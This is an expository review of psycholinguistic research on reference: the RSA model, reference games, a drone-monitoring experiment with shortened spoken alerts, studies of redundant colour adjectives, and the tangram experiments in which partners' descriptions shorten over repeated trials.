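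The harder rounds had the structure of the green circle game. For example, the message is a green monster, and the choices are a green monster in a red hat, a green monster in a blue hat and a robot in a red hat. "Blue hat" would have singled out one monster, but no message singles out the other, so the monster in the red hat is the better guess. People chose it or its equivalent 57 per cent of the time. When two objects were identical and no reasoning could help, they were right 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than even odds. The harder rounds require imagining a sender who tries to be informative, while in the easier rounds it is enough to imagine one who picks any true message at random, since the robot there has only one such message and the monster has two.

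With its parameters fitted to the data, the RSA model's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the average choices across speakers and listeners. But few individuals behaved like the average. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes people in these data as either splitting their choices about evenly or choosing the better answer at least three-quarters of the time. Franke and Degen found that most speakers, but fewer than half of the listeners, behaved as the model predicts. A designer who relied on the average would expect everyone to draw the inference some of the time, but some people usually draw it and others hardly ever do.

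Listeners may answer correctly without reasoning about the speaker. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (Mayn and Demberg, 2023) repeated the monster game and asked people to explain their choices. For about 27 per cent of the correct answers in the easier rounds, people gave some other reason, most often that the picture looked like the message, for instance because the robot's hat faced the same way in both. When the researchers swapped the pictures so that the target was no longer the odd one out, the advantage of the easier rounds shrank to about a fifth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. When they then replaced the monsters with plain coloured shapes, almost nobody gave such reasons, and the difference between easier and harder rounds was about the same as Franke and Degen had found. Some people therefore do reason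 about alternatives, and *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) links success to logical reasoning and to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think.

In all these games, the speaker chooses from a short list of words. If "robot" is added to the list, the red hat no longer indicates the robot, because the speaker could have named either creature. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*, point out that researchers usually write such lists by hand, which limits the models to small, prepared examples. Nobody could list everything a speaker might have said instead of "put the cup away". Tsvilodub and colleagues had language models propose the alternatives, which worked well, but the language models were less reliable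 at judging the proposals by the theory's formal measures.

### Short alerts about drones

A listener who reasons about the speaker also needs some idea of what kind of speaker she is. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) describes an experiment in which people interpreted prices and times more exactly when a "nerdy" character gave them. People may not adjust their interpretations in the same way for a machine. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they were told it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable.

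Das and colleagues tested whether people would fill in a machine's missing words under time pressure. Their 114 participants monitored four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed six readings for each drone, including battery, altitude and wind speed, and all 24 updated every 2.25 seconds. In each 17.25-second scene, three or four readings became critical, and participants had to click on them. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so participants had to notice the critical readings themselves or follow a spoken alert.

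Before each scene, participants received a briefing on some of the problems to come. The briefings covered 26 out of 35 problems in ten of the scenes and 10 out of 35 in the other ten. Everyone played all twenty scenes, 58 people with one assistant and 56 with the other.

The first assistant, which Das and colleagues call the pragmatic planner, extends the RSA speaker to a series of alerts. It starts from what the briefing covered, predicts how each possible alert would change the listener's beliefs, and picks the series that should make those beliefs most accurate. Time limits how much it can say, because no alert can start until the previous one has finished. Each scene has seven time slots. A full alert such as "drone 3, battery low" takes three, a short one such as "battery low" takes two, and a beep takes one. The other assistant, the baseline, gives full alerts in the order the problems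 arise, so it has time for only two and sometimes a beep.

In one scene, the briefing covers drone 1's battery, drone 3's wind speed and drone 4's altitude, but not drone 3's distance. The baseline announces drone 1's battery and drone 3's wind speed, both of which people already expect, and then beeps. The planner announces only "battery" for the first problem. It then names drone 3's distance in full and still has time for "altitude".

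### Whether people understood the short alerts

A listener who used only the words of the short alerts would have picked a correct reading 29.0 per cent of the time. People's first click after a short alert was correct 92.7 per cent of the time. By the end of the scene, they had resolved 95.3 per cent of the short alerts, compared with 97.9 per cent of the planner's full ones.

These figures overstate how well the short alerts worked, because Das and colleagues counted an alert as resolved if the person clicked on any critical reading that fitted it. If two batteries were low, clicking on either was enough. When the readings were counted separately, people caught 97.3 per cent of those that the planner named in full. For short alerts, they caught 88.8 per cent when one critical reading fitted the words, 82.4 per cent when two did and 72.7 per cent when three did. The 88.8 per cent rate is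 probably the fairest to compare with full alerts, since both had only one right answer, and it makes the gap 8.5 percentage points instead of 2.6. However, a short alert could lead people to more than one reading. When two critical readings fitted, people caught both 70 per cent of the time.

The briefing can't explain all of the difference between 29.0 and 92.7 per cent either, because someone who hears "battery low" can check the levels of all four batteries on the screen. To allow for this, Das and colleagues compared people's clicks with what those people had expected before the scene, when they marked each reading as "no", "maybe" or "yes". Each step up this scale raised the odds of a first click on that reading by 58 per cent, even after accounting for the displayed value. People were therefore using what they had learned from the briefing, but the experiment doesn't show how well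 they would have done from the screen alone.

In terms of the RSA model, this is evidence about the prior more than about reasoning from alternatives. A literal listener who remembered the briefing would also take "battery low" to mean drone 1. The 29.0 per cent is for a listener who ignores both the prior and the alternatives. A pragmatic listener could also have inferred from the missing words that the alert was about a problem in the briefing. In the scenes with fuller briefings, the planner named all nine unexpected problems in full, and every short alert was about a problem that the briefing had covered. Das and colleagues did not test whether people noticed this, and the results with the boots and mitts suggest that many would not.

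People correctly interpreted short alerts about 520 milliseconds sooner than full ones, measured from the start of the alert. Measured from the end, they were 620 milliseconds slower with short alerts because they needed extra time to work out the meaning, but the short recordings were 1,148 milliseconds shorter on average. The researchers had not planned this comparison. In the analysis they had planned, which followed how quickly people responded from one second to the next, they found no reliable difference between short and full alerts. It seems safe to say that short alerts did not slow people down, but it is less certain that they sped people up.

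### Whether leaving words out helped

With the planner, people caught 85.8 per cent of all critical problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for the baseline. Almost all the difference came from the scenes with thin briefings:

| Briefing | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Covered most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Covered few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Das and colleagues had predicted the opposite pattern. They expected the planner to help most when people already knew the most, because those listeners can fill in the most missing words.

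The planner did better mainly because it chose more useful things to announce. It alerted people to 94.1 per cent of the problems that the briefing had left out, compared with 38.3 per cent for the baseline. It also kept time free for later problems. The baseline announced none of the problems that arose in the fourth and fifth time slots, and people caught 47.3 per cent of them, compared with 89.5 per cent with the planner.

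Das and colleagues acknowledge that the two assistants differed in what they announced, when, and in how much detail, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of leaving words out. Their published schedule of alerts suggests that this benefit was small in the ten scenes with thin briefings, where the gain was largest. In seven of those scenes, the planner gave two full alerts, as the baseline did, and in six of the seven, one of its alerts was about the same problem as one of the baseline's. In one of the seven, the briefing covers drone 2's distance, and the baseline uses half its speaking time to announce it. The planner skips it and announces the two problems that people don't expect. The planner gave most of its short alerts (15 of 21) in the scenes with fuller briefings, where the gain was only 3.3 points.

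Short alerts might still be worth having if people liked or at least tolerated them. Participants rated the planner as helpful in 92.9 per cent of scenes and the baseline in 83.8 per cent, and they did not find the planner significantly more demanding or frustrating. One participant enjoyed working out the answers, but another complained, "I feel that only partly providing an answer slowed me down." Once a scene was over, the planner left people with no more accurate a picture of it than the baseline did, which would matter if they had to hand the job to someone else.

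The experiment made it easy for people to rely on the assistant's knowledge. The cover story said that "Mission Control" had given the participant and the assistant the same briefing, which made the briefing common ground in Clark's sense. Das and colleagues suggest that this may be why people cooperated with a machine in this experiment, although they had read less into messages from ChatGPT.

The planner could just as easily determine what to leave out, because the researchers had given it the contents of each briefing. But the briefings only approximated what people had in mind. Ratings before each scene showed that people remembered the thin briefings 93.6 per cent of the time and the fuller ones 88.0 per cent. The planner couldn't adjust for these lapses because everyone received the same alerts for each scene. Outside the laboratory, an assistant would have to infer what a person had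 noticed and remembered from her behaviour, and it would sometimes omit a word she needed.

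## Why speakers say more than they need to: the redundant adjective experiments

The drone assistant saved time by leaving out words its listeners didn't need, but people describing objects often include such words. Someone who wants the only cup on the table will often ask for "the blue cup". This is overspecification, or saying more than is needed to rule out every distractor (an object the speaker doesn't mean). Psychologists have studied it mostly through adjectives.

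Theories that try to predict what speakers say have trouble explaining redundant adjectives. Speakers who use them violate Grice's second maxim of quantity, and the basic RSA speaker has no reason to use them. If "small" fits only one pin, the literal listener is already certain which pin the speaker means, and adding "blue" can't make him more certain. The Incremental Algorithm does produce extra colour words, but it always makes the same choice for a given scene, while people's choices vary.

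### When people add a colour

Speakers add unnecessary colour words much more readily than unnecessary size words. Tarenskeen, Broersma and Geurts (2015) point out in *Overspecification of color, pattern, and size* that many people asking for a small yellow cup among big cups of several colours mention that it is yellow, though "small" would be enough. In the experiments reported in *Conceptualization in reference production* (van Gompel, van Deemter and colleagues, 2019), speakers added colour 79 per cent of the time when size alone would do, but added size only 7 per cent of the time when colour alone would do.

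The other objects in view also make a difference. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, had 78 students in Britain and Spain play a game with paper dolls. Each participant looked at a picture of a doll in three garments and asked the experimenter to click on the matching garment among four on a screen. The four were always of different kinds, so "the dress" was enough. Some participants saw garments in four different colours, while for the rest all four were the same colour. They mentioned the colour this often:

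| Language | Four colours | One colour |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 37% |
| Spanish | 59% | 5% |

In a parallel experiment with geometrical figures instead of clothes, English speakers mentioned colour 46 per cent of the time in multicoloured displays and Spanish speakers 14 per cent. When all the figures were the same colour, English speakers never mentioned it.

Koolen, Goudbeek and Krahmer had found a similar effect with pictures of furniture in 2013. Degen and colleagues quote two different sets of rates for that study in their preprint, but in both, speakers mentioned colour at most 10 per cent of the time when the furniture varied little, and at least 18 per cent when it varied more. Rubio-Fernández objects that each participant saw both kinds of scene, so a habit of mentioning colour in the more varied scenes could have carried over to the others. Each of her own participants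 saw only one kind.

People are also more likely to mention a colour when it is unusual for the object. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, analysed how 40 Dutch students described foods that ranged from red tomatoes to blue peppers. The more typical other people had rated a colour for the food, the less often speakers mentioned it (a correlation of −0.86). In a second experiment with 31 speakers, 75.3 per cent of descriptions included the colour when it was unusual and 14.3 per cent did when it was typical, and no speaker showed the opposite tendency.

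The odd colours were no brighter or more contrasting than the others, according to a program that estimates how much each part of a picture stands out. A blue pepper presumably draws attention because people know that peppers are not blue.

### Explanations based on the speaker

One explanation, from the psychologist Thomas Pechmann in 1989, is that people start talking before they finish looking over the display. Colour is easy to see and name, so a speaker may mention it before she notices that size would have been enough.

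This would explain why people add colour more than size, but it doesn't fit the usual word order. As Degen and colleagues point out, a speaker who says the colour as soon as she sees it should produce "the blue small pin". Pechmann heard only a few phrases like this. The explanation also works best for crowded displays. People can take in four garments at a glance, yet English speakers in the paper doll game nearly always mentioned the colour. It could explain why people mention colour more in varied scenes and for oddly coloured objects only if colour also came to mind faster when it was more distinctive.

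Another possibility is that speakers prefer some properties to others. Van Gompel, van Deemter and colleagues built this into a model called PRO (probabilistic referential overspecification). The modelled speaker first chooses a property that singles out the target. If several would do, she picks one at random, favouring the kinds of property people prefer. She then sometimes adds another property, depending on how much people like that property and how eager she is to overspecify. She starts with "small" for the small blue pin and often adds "blue", but for the big red pin she starts with "red" and seldom adds "big".

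PRO reproduces the difference between colour and size, and unlike the Incremental Algorithm it allows the same speaker to make different choices. But Degen and colleagues note that its preferences were estimated from the data separately for each condition of the experiment, and that its predictions would not change if the display contained more distractors. PRO would also need further rules to explain why speakers mention a blue banana's colour but not a yellow one's.

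Westerbeek and colleagues attribute that difference to attention, since speakers tend to mention what they notice. When van Gompel and colleagues showed people obvious differences in size and barely noticeable ones in colour, the usual preference for mentioning redundant colour disappeared. So that preference also seems to depend partly on how easily people can see colour in a given scene.

### Help for the listener's search

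Rubio-Fernández thinks researchers have paid too little attention to what the listener has to do. The listener must find the cup as well as know which cup the speaker means. The word "blue" lets the listener skip everything else if the cup is the only blue thing on a crowded table, but it doesn't help if everything there is blue. On this view, a colour word can be useful even when there is only one cup, because it contrasts the cup with the jugs and plates around it.

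She therefore predicted that speakers would mention colour more in multicoloured displays, and more in English than in Spanish. A listener who hears "the blue cup" can look for blue things before hearing the noun, while one who hears "la taza azul" may have found the cup before hearing "azul". Both predictions were correct, but the second has another possible explanation. Degen and colleagues suggest that English speakers can gain time by saying the colour while they search for the noun, which Spanish speakers can't do.

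Her second experiment tests more directly whether speakers have the listener in mind. Twenty-nine Spanish speakers asked the experimenter to click on one of twelve different objects in a grid. About half of them also heard a warning (which was false) that earlier participants had sometimes overlooked a second object of the same kind. The example in the warning was a big box and a small box, and it didn't mention colour. Participants mentioned the colour this often:

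| Instructions | Usual colour (brown dog) | No usual colour (silver toaster) | Odd colour (pink banana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 6% | 14% |
| With warning | 0% | 16% | 67% |

Only the increase for odd colours was statistically significant. If the warning had just made people wordier, they should have started saying "brown dog" as well. Rubio-Fernández thinks they were trying to keep the listener from first looking for the wrong colour, because someone who hears "banana" will probably begin by looking for something yellow. The sample is small, but the pattern is hard to explain only by what speakers notice, since the pictures were the same with and without the warning.

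The visual-search account fits less well for garments that were all the same colour. English speakers mentioned the colour 37 per cent of the time, although it could not help anyone find the garment. Rubio-Fernández suggests that colour matters so much for clothes that people expect to hear it, as in "little black dress". Speakers never mentioned colour for geometrical figures that were all the same colour, which supports her suggestion. But this reason is separate from helping the listener search, and it doesn't explain why Spanish speakers hardly ever mentioned the garments' colour.

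### Words that apply by degrees

Degen and colleagues keep the RSA model of the speaker but let a word fit an object to any degree between 0 and 1. Size words are less reliable than colour words because whether something is small depends on what the listener compares it with.

Suppose there is a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin. Let a size word have a value of 0.8 for the pins it fits and 0.2 for the others, and a colour word 0.99 and 0.01. When the speaker uses both words, the values multiply. The literal listener then scales the three values so that they add up to 1:

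| Words | Small blue | Big blue | Big red | Probability of the intended pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 |
| "small blue" | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.792 / 0.992 = 0.80 |
| "red" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.01 = 0.98 |
| "big red" | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.792 / 0.802 = 0.99 |

"Small" should exclude the big red pin but does so unreliably, so adding "blue" helps exclude it and supplies about a quarter of a bit of information. The colour would be redundant only if "small" were perfectly reliable. Adding "big" to "red" supplies only about a hundredth of a bit, because "red" already excludes both blue pins almost completely.

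The same arithmetic explains why colour is more useful in varied scenes. With two more big red pins, "small" gives the intended pin a probability of only 0.50, while "small blue" still gives it 0.80. If the only other pins are two big blue ones, both phrases give 0.67, so adding "blue" makes no difference.

The preprint's table gives different figures, 0.48 for "small" and 0.50 for "small blue", which do not follow from its printed formula but from replacing each value x with eˣ before scaling. That extra step matters most for redundant size. It puts "red" at 0.57 and "big red" at 0.52, so adding "big" now makes the listener less likely to choose the right pin. With a weight of 30 on informativeness and no penalty for extra words, the speaker says "small blue" 79 per cent of the time and "big red" 7 per cent. Van Gompel and colleagues observed these same rates, but Degen and colleagues chose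 the values 0.8 and 0.99 to come close to them, so the match is only an illustration.

With the same settings, the printed formula predicts that the speaker would say "small blue" more than 99 per cent of the time and "big red" 56 per cent, which is far too much redundant size. The formula can still produce 79 and 7 per cent, but only if it penalises extra words. A weight of about 23 works with a penalty that would by itself make the longer phrase about sixteen times less likely than the shorter one. The penalty can be the same for colour and size. So the difference in reliability can explain the difference between colour and size with or without the extra step, but without it the model has to assume that speakers care about brevity.

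### Testing the graded model

Degen and colleagues tested the model on pairs of people who communicated online through a chat box. The speaker saw which object was the target, and the listener had to click on it. The objects were in different positions on the two screens, so "the one on the left" would not identify the target. In the key trials, all the objects were of one kind, such as pins or staplers, and either size or colour alone would identify the target. The researchers analysed 2,076 trials from the 58 pairs that finished and seven that dropped out.

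Speakers again added colour much more often than size, and they added colour more often when fewer distractors shared the target's colour. They also added redundant size slightly more often in varied scenes, which Degen and colleagues believe nobody had shown before. The fitted model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.99 across conditions and 0.85 at the level of individual objects. The best-fitting reliability was 0.79 for size and 0.88 for colour.

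The fitted costs of mentioning size and colour were both close to zero (0.02 and 0.03, out of a possible 40), and Degen and colleagues concluded that they didn't need cost to explain the results. That conclusion may depend on the extra step used in their table, if they also used it when fitting the model. Cost did matter in their later experiment on nouns, where speakers could choose between "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" and were less likely to type the specific word when it was long.

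To study odd colours, Degen and colleagues asked people how well different descriptions fitted different objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, a yellow banana scored 0.98 as a "banana" and a blue one only 0.42. The blue one scored 0.92 as a "blue banana". Suppose a display also contains two other objects, which are given the average scores for things other than bananas. By the plain calculation, adding "blue" raises the probability of picking the blue banana from 0.81 to 0.88, while adding "yellow" leaves the probability for the yellow banana at 0.91. The model's predictions for individual objects correlated at 0.94 with what 61 pairs of people wrote, although the best version also needed general reliability values for colour words and nouns.

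In the same experiment, speakers sometimes called a yellow banana just "banana" even when the display included a banana of another colour, but they always mentioned the colour of a blue banana in such cases. Presumably they were relying on the listener to expect bananas to be yellow, much as the drone assistant relied on the briefing. Adjusting to what the listener would assume can therefore lead a speaker to say too much about one object and too little about another.

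The model uses the literal listener only to calculate which words are most informative, not to predict how often real listeners make mistakes. The literal listener would choose the wrong pin a third of the time on hearing "small", but real listeners chose the wrong object less than 1 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear what the degrees measure. Degen and colleagues consider whether it is how easy a property is to see, how well a word has worked in the past, or how much people disagree about the property. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because people agree even more about materials than about colours, yet they mention material redundantly only about as often as size. If the degrees measure how easy a property is to see, the account is close to the explanations based on attention and visual search, and much of what it adds is a better way to calculate the effect.

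*Too much information?* (2026), from a student magazine at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, argues that both accounts are necessary. It uses visual search to explain the results for crowded and colourful displays, and graded meaning to explain those for blue bananas. This division seems too neat, since the graded model also predicts the effect of colourful displays and Rubio-Fernández also has an explanation for odd-coloured bananas. The accounts differ most on what the listener gains from the extra word, which is more certainty about the right object on the graded account and a faster search for it on the visual-search account.

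### Whether extra words help the listener

If redundant words help listeners, they should respond faster, but the evidence conflicts. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira reported in 2006 that overspecification made comprehension harder. In 2011 Engelhardt and two colleagues found that people were slower to identify one of two figures when the adjective was unnecessary, as in "the red square" for a square next to a circle. Tourtouri, Delogu and Crocker (2021) describe a possible reason in *Rational Redundancy in Referring Expressions*. The listener may draw a false implicature, as with the brown wooden table, and then have to drop it.

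Researchers have made two main replies. Rubio-Fernández points out that nobody needs help to find one of two figures. In her own experiments with two-figure displays, speakers never added size and added colour less than a quarter of the time, so listeners in the 2011 experiment were hearing things people seldom say. Degen and colleagues suggest that redundant words slow listeners down when they are surprising. The 2011 result fits this, since unnecessary size words caused a longer delay than unnecessary colour words. The delay that Davies and Katsos found also fits, since they deliberately chose objects that people rarely describe with an adjective.

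Redundant size words may mislead in a way that redundant colour words don't. In a reading experiment by Fukumura and van Gompel, "the small towel" slowed readers down when there was only one towel, but "the white towel" did not. "Small" suggests that there is also a bigger towel, much as "the 50-foot-high pine" suggests a second pine, but the readers couldn't find a bigger towel.

Much of this research makes the wrong comparison for judging a speaker's choice. Fukumura and Carminati (2021) point out in *Overspecification and incremental referential processing* that earlier researchers usually kept the description the same and compared scenes where the adjective was necessary with scenes where it was not. But a speaker has one scene and must choose between a longer and a shorter description.

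Arts, Maes and colleagues (2011) compared longer and shorter descriptions in *Overspecification facilitates object identification*. People found a button faster after "large round white button" than after "round button". But they received the description first, and the researchers started timing only when the buttons appeared. The measurements therefore exclude the extra time needed to take in the longer description.

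Fukumura and Carminati tracked people's eye movements and varied whether they heard a description before the picture appeared or while looking at it. When people heard it beforehand, adding a colour word to a pattern word that was already sufficient helped them choose the object sooner. When they heard it while looking at the picture, and the pattern word came first, the extra colour word delayed them. Adding a pattern word to a sufficient colour word delayed them in both cases. An extra word therefore seems to help if it is much easier to use than the other words and comes early enough for the listener to search with it.

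This fits with an experiment in which Rubio-Fernández compared instructions such as "Give me the cup" and "Give me the blue cup" for the same display. Listeners were faster when the instruction included the colour, in every type of display she tested. In English, the colour word comes just before the noun, when the listener has little else to go on. The 2006 and 2011 findings probably hold for some redundant words, but they don't show that "the blue cup" is a bad way to ask for a cup on a crowded table.

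### Over-description by AI models

Das and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that AI models still systematically overspecify when they generate descriptions, and that people misunderstand them more often than they misunderstand human speakers. Overspecification alone is weak evidence against the models, because by the same standard English speakers overspecified 95 per cent of the time when describing colourful paper clothes.

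Using extra words is a less serious problem than being misunderstood. People add colour words mostly where the colour separates the target from its surroundings or corrects what the listener would expect, so if a model adds words and people still pick the wrong object, the model is probably adding the wrong ones. Researchers could test this by giving a model the single-colour displays, the multicoloured ones and the blue banana, and checking whether it adds colour words in the same cases as people do.

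## How descriptions shorten between regular partners: the tangram experiments

In most of the experiments on adjectives, the listener could only choose an object. In conversation, the listener can also ask "which one?", and if the same object comes up again, both people may remember what they called it last time. Clark and Bangerter objected that Olson's account ignored this. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had already studied it in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986) by letting pairs of people talk freely about the same hard-to-name figures again and again.

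Two Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, which are silhouettes made by arranging seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times with the figures in new orders, and learned after each trial which cards were in the wrong place. The eight pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

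The figures have no usual names. Different directors saw the same figure as an ice skater, a ballerina or a person with a leg sticking out at the back. On the first trial, directors used an average of 41 words per figure over 3.7 turns. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. The largest drop came between the first and second trials.

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) gives an example from this experiment. On the first trial, the director said that a figure looked like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot way above the other. The matcher asked whether it had a slanted diamond on the right side, and the director said yes. The exchange took 54 words and six turns. On the third trial, the director asked for "the person climbing the stairs" and the matcher said "okay", for a total of 11 words. On the sixth, they used four words: "um", "stair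 climber" and "okay".

The matchers also had less and less to say. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted how often each kind of exchange occurred, as a percentage of the figures placed:

| Trial | Matcher simply accepted the first version | Matcher asked for more detail | Matcher suggested a detail and asked if it was right | Further checking after an "okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% | 37% | 35% |
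| 2 | 55% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 88% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 84% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

Directors used fewer words by the sixth trial, although they had as much to distinguish as on the first. Picking one of 12 equally likely figures takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, each time. The pairs began with no agreed code for the figures, and much of their talk on the first trial went into making one.

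Descriptions also shortened within each trial, as the number of remaining figures fell from 12 to one and the director needed to supply less information. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position on the first trial, but only 0.4 fewer on the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the decline would be the same on every trial if only the number of remaining figures mattered. Descriptions on the sixth trial were only about eight words long, so they had less room to shrink. But the decline was also smaller as a share of the average description, at about 11 per cent per position on the first trial and 5 per cent on the sixth. This suggests that once a pair had a good name for a figure, they used it mostly regardless of how many other figures remained.

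### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the one-sided view of reference the literary model, because it treats the speaker as if she were writing for a distant reader. In their own account, a reference is finished only when both people believe that the listener has understood. It goes like this:

1. The speaker presents a description, x.
2. The listener accepts it, rejects it or waits for more. He can accept by saying "okay" or just by letting the conversation go on.
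3. If he doesn't accept it, either person can change it. They can correct it (a repair), add a further description y so that they now have x + y (an expansion), or drop x and use a different description z (a replacement).
4. The new version goes back to step 2.

In one case, a director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed, and on the next trial she used the matcher's description, calling the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

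Once both partners have accepted a description, it becomes part of their common ground, and the next reference can build on it. Psychologists call this process grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991) write in *Grounding in communication* that people have to update their common ground "moment by moment" to coordinate what they are doing.

### Least joint effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think that people in conversation try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener, from the first attempt at a description to its acceptance, rather than aim for the shortest sufficient description, as Full Brevity does. A speaker may therefore give a description she knows is inadequate, because she doesn't have time to plan a better one, because the full one is too complicated to take in at once, or because she won't know what the listener understands until she tries.

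Suppose an 8-word description works 70 per cent of the time, and when it fails the two people need 10 more words to sort it out. On average they use 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 11 words. A 20-word description that always works would be a waste of effort. But if each failure costs 50 words, the short description averages 23 and the long one is better. The right length depends on how cheaply the listener can reply, so the question changes from how long the description must be to how much the two must say between them. Braverman and Juba's result had a similar form, since the speaker could send fewer bits when the listener could tell her to stop. (The same sum bears on when a machine should ask before it acts.)

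Real effort is harder to add up because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had no common unit for the work a director puts into planning a description and the work a matcher puts into understanding it. Their principle also allows for both long and short opening descriptions, which makes it harder to refute than Full Brevity. The best evidence for their account is that shortening depends on the listener. They cite experiments from the 1960s by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that people shortened their descriptions more when listeners could answer than when they were talking into a tape recorder. Practice alone would not explain that difference.

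How much detail is enough also depends on the purpose of the conversation. If someone tells you where he lives, you need more detail to visit him than to make small talk at a party. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs add that listeners sometimes pretend to understand, because asking might offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent. In a job interview study they cite, interviewers often interrupted to clear something up, but applicants never did. An "okay" from someone in the applicant's position is therefore weaker evidence that the instruction was sufficient.

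### What people leave out

Eight pairs is a small sample. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment online, with 83 pairs in the version they analysed. The pairs typed in a chat box. On each of 72 trials, the director saw which of the 12 figures was the target, the matcher clicked on one, and both then learned whether the choice was right. Descriptions again became much shorter, though they started out shorter than the spoken ones. The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the last.

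Directors shortened a description more if the matcher had chosen correctly the last time that figure came up. After a mistake on one figure, directors did not write more about the next, so the effect was specific to the figure.

Between the first round and the last, directors dropped 94 per cent of pronouns, 93 per cent of words like "the" and "a", and 91 per cent of conjunctions, but only 59 per cent of nouns. Hawkins and his colleagues found that people tended to drop whole phrases, rather than cutting small words one by one as they might in a telegram. A director might start with "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" and end with "choir singer". On average, 2.77 grammatical links separated the words that disappeared together, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 for words deleted at random, a small but reliable difference.

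Words that a director used for only one figure in the first round were much more likely to last. The most distinctive words in a description had a 24 to 31 per cent chance of appearing in the final one, compared with about 2.5 to 6.6 per cent for words picked at random. This resembles the Greedy Heuristic's preference for properties that rule out the most distractors, except that the pair finds them by trying out a long description and then cutting it. Pairs also add new words, since 43 per cent of the words in the final descriptions had not been in the first ones.

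As the experiment went on, each pair's names for the tangrams became more stable and less like other pairs' names. There was no single best name that a listener could have known in advance.

### Listeners who were not part of the conversation

If the short names belong to a pair, a director who changes partners should have to start again. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had directors do six trials with one matcher and then six with another. They varied where the second matcher had been during the first conversation, and the director knew where that was. Each row below comes from eight groups of three students:

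| Second matcher during the first conversation | Director's words per figure, last trial with first matcher | Director's words per figure, first trial with second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched the director's figures and listened by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard everything but couldn't see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Did something else in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 |

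The first two kinds of matcher had seen and heard the same things, but those who had sat with the director finished their first trial in 70 seconds on average, compared with 128 for those who had watched by video. The difference in the number of words fell just short of statistical significance. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that speakers rely more on common ground with people who took part in a conversation, even silently, than with people who observed it. The video group came from a different university, though it had been about as fast as the others in the first six trials.

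Listening without seeing the figures did not help matchers. Directors used more words with them than with newcomers. Some of the original gain had also come from practice. Directors took 304 seconds on their very first trial, but 196 seconds on their first trial with a newcomer.

These numbers measure how much speakers thought they needed to say, which may be more than their listeners required. In 1989 Schober and Clark tested overhearers, who heard the conversation but could not take part in it, and found them less accurate than the matchers. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, that people in a conversation build their understanding together while overhearers only hear the result. An overhearer can't stop the director to ask about the diamond, and the director may move on before the overhearer has found the figure.

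Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed outsiders written descriptions from earlier tangram games and asked them to pick the figure each one described from the set of 12. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent expected by chance, even though they saw descriptions from many games in random order. Descriptions from the last round were only slightly harder to understand than those from the first, and in some kinds of game they were no harder.

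In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games with especially idiosyncratic names. Reading the descriptions in their original order, rather than shuffled, roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Having played in the original game multiplied the odds by a further 4.35, though some of that advantage may come from the original players trying harder rather than from being able to talk. Giving a new listener the whole transcript is useful, but the speaker will probably still have to say more than she did to the old one.

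### Shorthand for things to build

Naming a figure is simpler than telling someone how to build something. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions in human collaborative assembly* (McCarthy, Holdaway and colleagues, 2020), 48 pairs of people worked online to build towers from domino-shaped blocks. The Architect saw a target scene of two four-block towers and sent instructions of up to 100 characters at a time. The Builder placed the blocks and couldn't write back, but the Architect could see each placement as it happened. There were three different towers, and each combination of two came up four times.

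At first, Architects gave instructions block by block, for example to lay two blocks flat side by side. By the end, they wrote "upside down u one spot from left" and "long C 3 spots to right". They used about 11 fewer words each time the same combination was repeated. Accuracy also improved, though Builders got all but about one block right from the start.

Besides leaving out words, architects came to refer less often to blocks and more often to whole towers, so one name replaced several instructions. The Psychonomic Society's *From “Rush Hour” to a tidy room* gives a domestic example. Once a child knows that "Clean your room" means making the bed, vacuuming the floor and tidying the desk, the parent can give all three instructions in three words. A child from another family may not know that the phrase includes vacuuming the floor.

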